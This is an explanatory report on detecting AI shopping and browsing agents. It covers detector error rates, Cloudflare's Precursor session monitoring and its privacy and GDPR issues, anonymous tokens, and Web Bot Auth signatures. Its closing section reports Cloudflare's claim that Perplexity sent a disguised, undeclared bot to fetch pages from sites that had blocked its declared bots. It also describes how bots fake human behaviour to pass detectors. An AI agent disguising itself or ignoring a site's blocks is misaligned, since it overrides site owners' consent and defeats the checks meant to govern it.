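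Suppose a shop has a million visitors, 0.2% of them agents, and a detector with 99% recall. The detector flags 1,980 of the 2,000 agents. If f is 1%, it also flags 9,980 of the 998,000 other visitors, so only 17% of the visitors it flags are agents. The table shows how precision changes with f, and how it would change at Clarity's base rate of 0.09% or if agents grew to 5% of visitors.

| False positive rate | False flags at b = 0.2% | Precision at b = 0.2% | Precision at b = 0.09% | Precision at b = 5% |
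|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,980 | 17% | 8% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 998 | 66% | 47% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 99% | 98% | 99.96% |

Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low depends on the base rate. When recall is close to 100% and the false positive rate equals the base rate, about half the flags are wrong.

Better recall helps much less. Axelsson made this point about software that looks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example was a computer system that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower that only to 58%.

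Agents might become common enough to ease the false-alarm problem, though Axelsson saw no reason to expect that of intrusions. Agents' browser traffic on DataDome's network more than quadrupled between August and September, and Microsoft Clarity recorded 60% growth in Muse sessions between 18 and 28 November. Part of the Muse growth may not last, since Meta was paying Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase over the Black Friday weekend.

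The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the field counts. Telltale Bot's 0.2% includes any false positives. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of other visitors, about half of the agents it counted were something else. If it flagged no one wrongly but missed half the real agents, the true share was 0.4%. Its false positive rate can't have been much above 0.2%, because it flagged only 0.2% of all visitors. That is a tighter limit than the laboratory studies can provide, but the detector's precision could still be almost any value.

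### What a perfect test result can prove

With browser and behavioural data combined, FP-Agent made no mistakes on its test set, which included about 109 human sessions. At the usual 95% confidence, this result rules out only false positive rates above roughly 2.7%. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human sessions, its chance of flagging none of n independent human sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 2.7% and n is 109.

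Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of the n patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. With a false alarm rate of 2.7%, a detector would wrongly flag about 27,000 of the shop's million visitors, and only 7% of its flags would be right.

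Even the 2.7% limit is optimistic, because the sessions were not independent. Wang and colleagues recorded several sessions from each of 56 students, and a student who types and scrolls in an unusual way probably does so in every session. Counting each student once raises the limit to about 5%.

By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.1% would take 3,000 independent human sessions without an error, and showing that it is below 0.002% would take 150,000. Large shops have that many visitors; those in Clarity's sample averaged more than half a million human sessions each on 28 November. But a shop, like an ad-fraud firm, doesn't know for certain which visitors are human. The sample would also have to include the kinds of visitor missing from the FP-Agent test, since a detector could be almost perfect on students and still constantly flag people who use screen readers.

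### Matching the response to the error rate

A site can log suspected agents even when most of its flags are wrong, as long as nobody acts on the entries. It can also count agents with a poor detector, provided it knows the error rates. In the example with an f of 1%, the detector flags 1.2% of visitors, six times the true share. If m is the flagged share, the site can recover the true one:

b = (m − f) / (r − f)

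This gives back 0.2%, but the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the site estimated f at 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would get 0.3%. Changes over time are safer to interpret, as long as the detector and the mix of other visitors stay the same.

False alarms do much more harm when a site blocks the visitors it flags. The average shop in Clarity's sample had about 510 agent sessions on 28 November. A detector with an f of 0.1% would also have flagged about 560 human sessions that day, so a shop that blocked every flagged visitor would have turned away more people than agents. Blocking the agents would have gained the shop little if most of them were harmless. Cequence examined a sample of 281,627 agent visits and found that in 85% of them the agent only read pages or compared products.

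Closing accounts is worse, because the detector checks a regular customer many times. If f is 0.1% per visit and the errors are independent, a customer who visits 50 times a year has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. A customer whose screen reader triggers the detector could be flagged on every visit, so waiting for a second flag would not protect them.

False alarms also wear down the staff who review them. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a company wastes effort on the many false signals if it acts on every one, but gets no benefit from the detector if it ignores them all. It proposes waiting-time policies, under which the company does not respond to each signal immediately.

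Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. A customer mistaken for an agent then has to enter a confirmation code but doesn't lose the whole visit.

### Combining evidence over a session

A site that waits before judging a visitor can collect more evidence, and the effect of each new signal is easy to calculate using odds. At a base rate of 0.2%, the odds that a visitor is an agent are 1 to 499. A signal that appears in 99% of agent visits and 1% of others multiplies those odds by 99. The new odds are 99 to 499, which is the 17% probability given earlier. If a second signal appears that is equally good and unrelated to the first, the odds rise to 9,801 to 499, a probability of 95%. A rule that required both signals would still catch 98% of agents.

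The gain depends on the signals failing for different reasons. Somebody who fills in a form with a password manager on a phone produces neither key presses nor pointer movement, so the absence of both is little more evidence of an agent than the absence of one. If half of the people who wrongly trigger one signal also trigger the other, seeing both raises the probability of an agent from 17% to only 28%. Ten measurements of typing can be less informative than one measurement of typing and one of the network address.

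Network data is particularly useful for detecting Muse, the busiest agent in Clarity's count. In a DataDome sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A shop could apply a behavioural detector only to visitors from such networks, where agents are less rare, and so avoid false alarms for nearly everyone browsing from home. This would miss any agent that runs in the customer's own browser.

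Evidence can also build up across many visits. In September, a large telecom company began receiving automated traffic that looked like an ordinary desktop browser. Pogorelec reports that it signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and added devices to the basket. When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its cloud browsers together. Thousands of visitors updating at once are hard to explain otherwise, even though an up-to-date browser is no evidence that any one visitor is automated. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

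## Cloudflare Precursor and the privacy cost of watching whole sessions

A site that gathers evidence over a whole session has to record every visitor, because it doesn't know in advance which are agents. Cloudflare began rolling out its tool for this, Precursor, to all its customers on 13 July 2026, according to the company's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Whether the benefit justifies the recording depends on how accurate the tool is and what happens to the data.

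### From page script to bot score

Cloudflare's servers sit between a website and its visitors, so the company can add a script to each page as it passes through. The site owner only has to turn Precursor on. Cloudflare builds the script anew for each page and obfuscates it, deliberately making the code hard to read. This slows down bot developers trying to learn what the script checks, as well as researchers studying what it collects.

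The script runs in the visitor's browser and detects pointer movement, key presses, changes of focus (such as moving from one form field to the next) and whether the page is visible or hidden behind another tab. It holds these events in memory and sends them to Cloudflare at regular intervals, so the site can respond during the visit.

Small programs on Cloudflare's servers, called evaluators, then look for contradictions between the streams of events. Elmore and Wolters give the examples of checking whether pointer activity fits the time the page was visible and whether keys were pressed only while a text field had focus. A program that moves the pointer in a hidden tab would fail the first check. Evaluators raise signals, which Cloudflare uses to adjust the visitor's bot score, a number from 1 to 99 that is low for probable bots. The evidence accumulates throughout the session, so a bot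 cannot erase it by reloading the page.

The site owner decides what happens next. Cloudflare's documentation, *Precursor*, describes two modes. In Monitor mode, the tool collects data without changing scores. In Armed mode, it can lower a score and so trigger the site's own rules for blocking or challenging visitors. It can also cancel a visitor's clearance, a cookie recording that they have passed a challenge, so a customer who passed one on arrival may face another during the same visit.

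A shop can also show a short challenge page to visitors without a verified session, either across the whole site or only at checkout. Programs that aren't browsers, such as the servers behind a phone app, may fail this challenge, so Cloudflare advises sites to exempt the addresses those programs use.

### Cloudflare's case for watching the whole session

Cloudflare already checks visitors at single points, such as logins and checkouts, with Turnstile, its replacement for CAPTCHAs. Turnstile runs nearly 3 billion times a day but reveals little about what visitors do between those points. Elmore and Wolters argue that a modern bot can run a real browser, pass a challenge and seem human for a few seconds, but that seeming human for a whole visit is much harder.

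Cloudflare's main example is mouse movement. Bot developers often disguise a pointer's path by adding random noise, but human movement also has physical regularities. The pointer tends to move in an arc because the hand pivots at the wrist. People need a moment between seeing a checkbox and clicking it, and even a steady hand trembles at a characteristic rate. A bot might imitate all of this convincingly once but repeat itself over dozens of movements.

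The launch post gives little evidence that sites need to watch whole sessions. It contrasts a person's pointer path with one produced by an automation library, in which the pointer moves in straight lines at constant speed and keeps returning to the same spot. A site could catch such a simple program without watching for long. The FP-Agent experiment provides some independent support for longer observation, since its score from behaviour alone kept rising for about three minutes. But none of its seven agents moved the pointer continuously, so a site could have suspected them after a few clicks. Long observation probably matters most for programs that imitate people well, and Cloudflare has published no test against those.

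InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who feared that Cloudflare's description of human mouse movement would help bot designers imitate it. That danger is probably small, because researchers have published models of how people move a mouse since at least 2007.

Elmore and Wolters say that Precursor improves precision, but neither their post nor the documentation gives a precision, recall or false positive rate. The documentation warns that sites that turn on Precursor without having used Cloudflare's older, one-time check may see more traffic with scores below 30, which Cloudflare treats as probably automated. The increase could come from catching more bots, mislabelling more people, or both. Even a small false positive rate can flag more people than agents, so a shop cannot tell from this information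 whether it is safe to block visitors with low scores.

Precursor was still in open beta in August, when InfoQ reported that it would stay free until general release. Cloudflare had promised a general release later in 2026, but in November its documentation did not mention the release.

### What Cloudflare says it won't do with the data

According to the launch post, the script records the timing and rhythm of key presses but not which keys were pressed. Cloudflare says it evaluates patterns, not individual actions, and uses the signals only in its own bot detection. It also says it does not show them to the site owner or connect them to accounts, login identities or lasting profiles.

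These limits rule out some of the worst uses, such as a shop using Precursor to read what a customer typed and then deleted. But the browser still sends the events, and Cloudflare looks for patterns in them only after they arrive. The company also logs some observations about sessions to improve its detection, and the post does not say how long it keeps them. Most of the protection therefore depends on Cloudflare keeping its promises. Outsiders could check part of it with a research browser, described below, that can trace whether the identity of a pressed key leaves the page.

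Hiding the signals from site owners also means that if Precursor wrongly challenges a customer three times in one visit, the shop's staff cannot look up which behaviour caused it.

Some critics worry more about who holds the data than about the data itself. Cloudflare says it handles more than 20% of the web, and InfoQ quotes a Hacker News user who finds it alarming that one company is becoming the "arbiter of all things bots". A person whom Precursor mistakes for a bot may have the same problem on many unrelated websites.

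### How behaviour identifies people

Data that distinguishes people from agents can also distinguish people from one another. The largest study of this, *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025), analysed which websites an average of 150,000 people a day visited over two years. It tested whether a tracking company could recognise people after they deleted their cookies or received a new network address, by comparing the sites they visited before and after.

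On average, people lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of browsing after the change, and 90% within ten minutes. Losing this much anonymity may only narrow the list of candidates without identifying the person. With more than 10 to 15 days of browsing after the change, the researchers' model identified the right person in 71.5% of cases.

An advertising network could do this, and so could a company that protects a large share of the web, if it linked its records. A single shop could not, because it sees only visits to its own pages. Precursor keeps its data separate for each session and site, so this study measures what would become possible if Cloudflare dropped that limit.

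Crichton and colleagues also explain why it helps to combine browsing habits with browser fingerprints. An earlier technique for matching fingerprints wrongly matched 0.61% of pairs from different browsers. Comparing one visitor with 100,000 others would therefore produce about 610 false matches along with the right one. If browsing habits first rule out most of the candidates, the same technique produces far fewer false matches. The researchers calculate that the combination could reach an F1 score of 0.869 among 100,000 people.

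The kind of data Precursor collects, typing and pointer movement, can also identify people. *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Bara, Tariq and Hengartner) describes earlier work in which a classifier told 112 typists apart without error. It also cites a system that recognises people by their mouse movements. That system wrongly accepted 1.18% of impostors and wrongly rejected 1.96% of genuine users.

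Such a system is better at confirming who someone is than at identifying an unknown person among many. At that error rate, a bank that checks a login against one customer's profile would catch nearly 99% of impostors, but a search of 100,000 profiles for an unknown visitor would return about 1,180 wrong matches. The risk from typing and pointer data is therefore greatest when a site already has a short list of candidates, such as the members of one household or the owners of a few suspicious accounts.

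### How common the scripts are

Bara and colleagues were the first to measure how many websites use typing and pointer data to recognise people or bots. They modified a research version of Firefox that marks keyboard and mouse data and follows it through a page's scripts to see whether it leaves the browser. In a test on scripts from 15 companies that sell such recognition, the modified browser traced the data in 14, up from 3 before the changes.

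In March and April 2025, they sent this browser to the 20,000 most popular websites, 500 bank sites and more than 1,000 shops. It clicked, typed and scrolled on each page it reached. Classifiers then picked out scripts that might be used for recognition, and the researchers inspected those by hand.

| Pages | Sites reached | Sites with a confirmed script | Sites with a suspected script |
|---|---|---|---|
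| Main pages, most popular sites | 13,278 | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Main pages, banks | 462 | 0.65% | 0% |
| Login pages, banks | 462 | 4.55% | 0% |
| Login pages, other sites | 500 | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| Checkout pages, Shopify shops | 507 | 0% | 37.08% |

Banks mostly confined the scripts to their login pages, where a stolen password does the most harm. The Shopify figure comes from a script that loads only at checkout. Bara and colleagues suspect it detects fraud but found no documentation to confirm this.

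Many websites already collect behavioural data for marketing, despite the low figures for recognition scripts on main pages. On the 13,278 popular sites, the browser found 2,913 scripts that sent out mouse or keyboard data. Most of the ones the researchers examined belonged to analytics services, heatmaps (which show where visitors click) or session replay, which reconstructs a visit like a video. The true figures for recognition scripts may be higher than the table suggests, because some sites blocked the crawler as a bot, and those sites are probably the most likely to use such scripts.

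The crawl took place more than a year before Precursor's launch. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of websites, and one in 50 of those turned Precursor on, 0.4% of all sites would run it, about the same share as used any such script in 2025. It would run on ordinary pages as well as login pages. According to the documentation in July, a site's rules could change how strictly Precursor treated a page but could not switch it off there.

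### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, including through online identifiers such as cookies. Precursor's events arrive with an IP address and a session cookie, so they are almost certainly personal data, even if the shop never learns the visitor's name.

Biometric data is a narrower category, which includes behavioural characteristics only where technical processing of them allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. A bank that compares a customer's typing rhythm with a stored profile to confirm who is logging in is processing biometric data, but a detector that only decides whether a visitor is a person or a program is not. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

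In July, Cloudflare's page now titled *Precursor* referred to the tool's "behavioral and biometric detections". By November, the page no longer used the word "biometric". The data's legal category depends on what Cloudflare does with it, so the change of wording has little effect by itself.

A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a website to get consent before storing information on a user's device or reading information from it, whether or not the information is personal. The directive exempts storage or access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applies the consent rule to scripts that make a browser send information back, even if the device holds that information only briefly. On this reading, the rule would cover Precursor's buffered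 events.

The French regulator, the CNIL, has applied the French version of this rule to Google's reCAPTCHA, which also collects information in the background to recognise bots. In 2023 the CNIL fined Cityscoot, a scooter rental company, €125,000. According to the law firm Hunton, the CNIL found that reCAPTCHA collected hardware and software information from users' devices and sent it to Google for analysis, and that Cityscoot had not obtained the required consent.

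Cityscoot had argued that reCAPTCHA was strictly necessary for logging in securely. Wide Angle, a company that analysed the decision, thinks this is partly right. European regulators accept that some security cookies need no consent, provided the company uses them only for security.

Later the same year, the CNIL fined NS Cards France, an electronic payment company, €105,000. CNIL's *Electronic payment* lists the company's use of reCAPTCHA among the failings. Both fines also covered more serious violations, including Cityscoot's near-constant location tracking and NS Cards France's poor password protection, so they don't show how large a fine for a violation involving reCAPTCHA alone would be.

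Neither decision concerned a tool that follows whole sessions. A shop using Precursor has a better argument than Cityscoot in one respect, because Cloudflare says it uses the signals only to detect bots. But Cloudflare also logs session data to improve its product, which a regulator might consider a separate purpose. The shop would also have to explain why it is strictly necessary to record people who are only reading product pages. Asking for consent is a poor solution, since a bot can refuse it.

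In November 2025, the European Commission proposed easing this rule to let sites read personal data from a device without consent when this is necessary for the security of a service the user has requested. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The change would make Precursor easier to justify at checkout, but a site would still have to show that it collects no more than it needs.

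### People whose behaviour looks automated

Cloudflare's examples of human mouse movement all involve a hand on a mouse. Someone who controls the pointer with their eyes or head does not pivot at the wrist, and someone with Parkinson's disease has a different tremor. Dictation software may insert a whole sentence at once, as a password manager does with a login.

The check that key presses occur only in text fields could also cause trouble for people who cannot use a mouse. They often move around a page with the Tab and arrow keys, and many of those key presses happen outside any text field. Cloudflare may well allow for this, but it has not described how Precursor treats such visitors.

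Privacy tools create a different problem, because the more evidence they block, the more their users look like bots. A visitor who blocks scripts sends Precursor no events, and one who deletes cookies loses the clearance they have earned. Mozilla (2026) describes people meeting block pages, registration walls and endless CAPTCHAs when they read news in a private window or shop through a VPN, which hides their network address. Mozilla has an interest in the issue because it makes a browser with privacy protections, and it gives no figures for how often this happens.

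Research on agent detectors also lacks measured error rates for any of these groups. Neither the FP-Agent experiment nor the study by Choudhary and colleagues reported results for people who use screen readers or other assistive technology. An average error rate for all visitors could hide a high error rate for one group. If 1% of a shop's customers navigate by keyboard and a detector wrongly flags half of them, that adds only half a percentage point to its overall false positive rate, but the flagged customers may be unable to use the shop.

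Cloudflare or an independent group could test this by asking people who use assistive technology to complete ordinary purchases. If a detector flagged none of 300 independent participants, its false positive rate for that group would probably be below 1%. A site can reduce the harm by offering a confirmation code instead of another behavioural challenge.

### Collecting less behavioural data

One option is to record time less precisely. In the FP-Agent experiment, the students averaged about 120 milliseconds between key presses, and every agent that typed averaged less than 10. If a script rounded these gaps to the nearest 50 milliseconds, all the agents' averages would become zero, while most of the students' gaps would not. The site could still separate most people from such agents, but it could no longer distinguish Skyvern's 9.5 milliseconds from Browser Use's 5.3. Rounding should also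 make individual typists harder to recognise, though how much harder would need testing.

Coarse timing would remove some of Cloudflare's evidence. A hand's normal tremor repeats roughly ten times a second, and measuring a rhythm requires more than two samples per cycle, so a script would need more than 20 samples a second to measure the tremor. The script by Kang and colleagues records the pointer up to about 60 times a second and could in principle capture it, but a script limited to ten samples a second could not. That limit would make it harder for a site to detect a bot that imitates everything about human movement except the tremor.

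Bara and colleagues recommend processing the raw events on the visitor's device and sending only summaries, such as how irregular the typing was. They found some scripts already do this. The website then receives much less data that could identify a person. But a bot developer can study how the script calculates its summary and send a false one. The detection company also has no raw recordings to examine when a new agent appears.

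Bara and colleagues also call for fixed deletion periods. If a site deletes events when the session ends, nobody can later steal them or use them for another purpose. But the site also can't investigate a fraud that a customer reports a month later, or retrain its detector on old visits. A site could compromise by deleting ordinary sessions quickly and keeping only those that led to a disputed payment.

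The researchers want companies to disclose what they collect and let visitors opt out. Bots could use an unconditional opt-out to avoid detection, but a site could offer a different check to anyone who refuses, such as logging in or entering a code. The researchers also want regulators to restrict code obfuscation, which they consider unjustified because the scripts they studied mostly collect data and leave the analysis to the server. Cloudflare would probably object that readable code would show bot developers which events to fake.

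### Anonymous tokens

Privacy Pass avoids recording visitors' behaviour. It was created in 2018 so that users of Tor, an anonymity network, would see fewer of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A visitor passes a check once and receives a batch of tokens, then uses one at each later website instead of passing another check. The websites can verify a token but cannot find out who received it.

One version achieves this with a blind signature. The issuer has a public key, made up of the numbers N and e, and a secret number d. The browser creates a random token, whose hash (a scrambled numerical summary) is h. It then picks another random number, r, and sends the issuer

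h · rᵉ (mod N)

The issuer raises this number to the power d. The keys are chosen so that d undoes e, so the result is hᵈ · r. The browser divides by r and keeps hᵈ, a valid signature on its token. A website checks the signature by raising it to the power e, which recovers h. The issuer saw only the number disguised by r, so it cannot recognise the token later, even if it compares records with the website.

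A plain token shows only that somebody once passed the check. A bot operator could pay people to collect tokens, and Mozilla notes that an issuer cannot easily cancel tokens already in circulation. The issuer a visitor uses can also reveal something about them, such as a subscription to a particular service.

Apple has used Privacy Pass since 2022 in its Private Access Tokens, which depend on proof from the device that its hardware and software are approved. An attacker therefore needs many devices to collect tokens in bulk, which is expensive. Mozilla objects that if websites came to rely on the system, people would need hardware from one of a few manufacturers to use the web normally. The system also protects privacy only if two of the organisations that run it do not share their records.

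In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a broader scheme, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Any service that can check that its users have something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, could vouch for them. The browser would exchange this endorsement for a credential that a website, or a company acting for it, can adjust as the visitor behaves well or badly. The site would learn that a service it trusts had vouched for the visitor, but not which service.

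The adjustable part builds on a design called Anonymous Credit Tokens. A visitor's credential might hold 100 credits, and each request spends some of them. After each request, the site returns an updated credential without learning the balance. A site can end a session by withholding the updated credential, according to IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026). The visitor also cannot use the same credential for several requests at once, which makes it harder to share among a thousand bots. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring this method to limit AI agents' request rates.

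PACT's privacy protections also make it harder for sites to judge new visitors. A site cannot tell which service vouched for a new visitor, so it has to give everyone the same initial access, based on how far it trusts the least reliable service it accepts. It also has trouble noticing when one service is vouching for bots. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would score each service without exposing individual visitors. When Mozilla described the design, it did not yet have finished specifications or a full security analysis. People without a suitable endorsement would still face CAPTCHAs or have to create an account.

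The tokens also serve a different purpose from Precursor. Cloudflare says in its announcement that they can prove "a human is in the loop", but as Mozilla describes them, an agent can carry its user's credential or have its operator vouch for it. A shop could then limit each visitor's activity without learning whether the visitor is a person or an agent. That may be enough to prevent mass scraping or password testing, but a shop that wants to ask for confirmation only when an agent is buying still needs a detector or an agent that identifies itself.

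## Web Bot Auth: agents that sign their requests

An agent can name itself in a header, but any program can copy the name. Web Bot Auth lets a website check the claim. The agent's operator adds a digital signature to each request, and the site verifies it with a key the operator published. A site that receives a valid signature doesn't have to infer from typing or pointer movement that the visitor is an agent.

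*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the scheme, describes problems with each of the existing ways operators identify their bots. An operator can publish a list of network addresses, but one that rents cloud servers doesn't own their addresses, and a dedicated block is expensive. An operator can also agree on a password with a few websites, but not with every site on the internet. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

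### One signed request

The operator first generates a pair of keys, a secret one that makes signatures and a public one that can only check them. It can therefore publish the public key safely, and does so in a file called a key directory, at a standard location on its own domain.

The ChatGPT agent request that Willison published in August 2025 carried three extra headers. Signature-Agent named chatgpt.com, where the site could find the key directory. Signature held the signature itself. Signature-Input listed what the agent had signed and gave some further details.

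| Item | Value in this request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed parts | The website's name, the method (such as fetching a page or submitting a form), the path of the page, and the Signature-Agent header | Changing any of them makes the signature invalid |
| Created | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | Start of validity |
| Expires | One hour later | End of validity |
| Key ID | A code calculated from the public key | Tells the site which key to use |
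| Nonce | A random value | Lets the site notice a repeated request |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Gives the purpose of the signature |

The agent's software writes these items as a short text and signs it with the secret key. The website rebuilds the text from the request it received, downloads the directory from chatgpt.com, finds the key with the matching code and uses it to check the signature against the text. If somebody changed the path in transit, the two texts differ and the check fails. The site also checks the expiry time. It can keep a copy of the directory so that later requests need no download.

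*How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, by the bot-detection company Castle, reproduces OpenAI's key directory. The directory contains a key, valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025, whose ID matches the one in Willison's request.

Small mistakes in a site's checking code can make a genuine signature fail. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek, who built their own check for ChatGPT agent, report that a site must leave the search terms out of the path, must not add a second set of quotation marks around the agent's name, and must read the order of the signed parts from the request. They found their mistakes by comparing their results with those of Cloudflare's published code.

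### Copied requests and stolen keys

Someone who obtains a signed request can send it again until it expires. They cannot use it at another shop, because the shop's name is one of the signed parts. ChatGPT agent also signed the method and path, so a copy would work for only one page. But it did not sign search terms or form contents, so a thief could change those.

The draft's minimum requirement is weaker, because an agent has to sign only the website's name and its own Signature-Agent header. A copied signature would therefore work for any request to that site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A site can reject a nonce it has already seen, but the draft does not require agents to include one. Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, wrote in October that he and a colleague feared the method might not be secure enough for identifying bots. They proposed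 tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which would make a copy useless on any other connection.

A stolen secret key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but it has no way to warn websites that already hold a copy of the directory. Each website keeps accepting the key until its copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

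### An unfinished standard

Web Bot Auth builds on an established standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), which describes how to sign parts of any web request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as a Proposed Standard in February 2024. Web Bot Auth adds rules for bots, such as where to publish keys and which parts of a request to sign.

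Those rules are still a draft. The IETF set up a working group for them in October 2025. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was due to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but it didn't adopt the draft by Meunier and Major until 1 September. The Signature-Agent header has also changed during development. It used to contain only an address, but now also needs a label that links it to a particular signature. Willison's example uses the old form, which websites may still accept.

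### Which agents sign

OpenAI began signing ChatGPT agent's requests on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome. Soon afterwards, Castle tested four agents and found that only OpenAI's signed its requests. Some of those results are now out of date. In August 2025, Cloudflare named Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, among the first agents it recognised by signature.

| Agent | Where it runs | Does it sign? |
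|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's cloud | Yes, since July 2025 |
| ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | OpenAI's cloud | Yes |
| Google-Agent | Google's cloud | Some requests |
| Browserbase | Browserbase's cloud | Not in Castle's test, but recognised by Cloudflare since August 2025 |
| Skyvern | Skyvern's cloud | Not in Castle's test |
| Comet | The user's computer | Not in Castle's test |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* advises site owners to let signed requests through their firewalls. Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* reports that not all of Google's bots use the scheme. A site that blocked every unsigned request in Google-Agent's name would therefore turn away some genuine ones.

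The agents that sign their requests run in a company's cloud, where the company can keep its signing key secret. It is harder to give a trustworthy signature to agents that run on the user's own computer, which are also the hardest to detect from connection data. Cloudflare has published code for a Chrome extension that signs requests, but if every customer's copy contained the same secret key, any customer could extract it and sign as the agent. A separate key for each customer would let websites track that person, which Meunier and Major warn against. The developer could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but it would then learn which sites its customers visit.

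### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed those parts of the request, and that the named web address published the matching public key. Meunier and Major stress that it does not establish who operates the agent. A site can attribute a request to OpenAI only because it already knows that OpenAI controls chatgpt.com. Repeated signatures from an unfamiliar domain show only that the same party has returned.

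Lists of verified bots provide some of the missing information. Cloudflare checks who runs a bot and whether it can recognise the bot's requests by address or signature, then adds the bot to a directory that its customers can use in their access rules. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control what it does.

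All those users share OpenAI's signature, so a shop still cannot tell which of them a request is for or what that person approved. Castle gives the example of someone using an authenticated agent to guess passwords. The working group's charter excludes authenticating users and tracking bots' reputations.

Several parties can sign the same request, but their signatures don't show who authorised it. In an example by Meunier and Major, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a rented cloud browser, which adds its own signature over the first. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act on its behalf, much less that Alice agreed to buy anything.

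### Adding the customer's authority

Payment companies have tried to fill this gap. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which is built on Web Bot Auth. Visa vets the agents and gives shops their public keys. The tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send payment details and signed information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses Web Bot Auth too.

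This gives the shop a known customer and a means of payment. But the agent signs the request, so the signature alone is evidence of what the agent reported about the customer, not of what the customer said.

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, customers sign to authorise an agent's purchases. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy later signs a description of the purchase, with limits such as a maximum price. If the shop and the customer later disagree, they have a record of what the customer authorised.

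A signed basket is a much more precise record than a general authorisation to buy. A customer who authorises running shoes for up to $120 may still be unhappy with the pair the agent chooses. Signing the basket avoids that dispute, but the customer has to be there at checkout. Neither scheme covers what an agent does besides paying, such as posting a review or copying a catalogue.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

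An operator that identifies some of its bots can still send others anonymously. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. The bots in dispute fetched pages to answer questions and were not shopping agents. Perplexity's declared bots identified themselves by name and IP address, not by signature.

Some Cloudflare customers complained that their content still appeared in Perplexity's answers even though they had blocked its declared bots. To test this, Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to ban all bots from them. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers described their content in detail.

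Cloudflare said that when a site blocked the declared bots, Perplexity switched to an undeclared one. This bot identified itself as Chrome on a Mac, used addresses outside Perplexity's published list and moved between networks. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to it, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. After Cloudflare blocked the undeclared bot, Perplexity's answers about the test sites became vaguer. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

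Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared traffic.

A Perplexity spokesman called the accusation a sales pitch. The company then argued that its assistant fetches a page only because a user has asked about it, unlike a crawler that collects pages in bulk. It also said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of Browserbase's other customers. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase.

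The evidence from the test domains is strong because no search engine had indexed them and the answers got worse when Cloudflare blocked the undeclared bot. In its argument about users, Perplexity defends fetching the pages rather than denying that it did. The figure of 3 to 6 million requests is less certain. Cloudflare identified the bot partly by its fingerprint, which can show which browser service sent a request without showing which customer rented it. Cloudflare did not publish enough data for outsiders to check the attribution.

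Signatures would not have settled the dispute, because Perplexity could have sent requests without signing them. Cloudflare needed test sites and traffic analysis to find the undeclared bot. It could then penalise Perplexity by withdrawing the benefits of having a declared bot.

### Objections to signing

Signatures are more useful for letting trusted agents in than for keeping bad ones out, because signing is voluntary and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its domain and register another. Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can avoid identifying themselves and that honest ones may not sign consistently. Meunier and Major accept this and say the scheme is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

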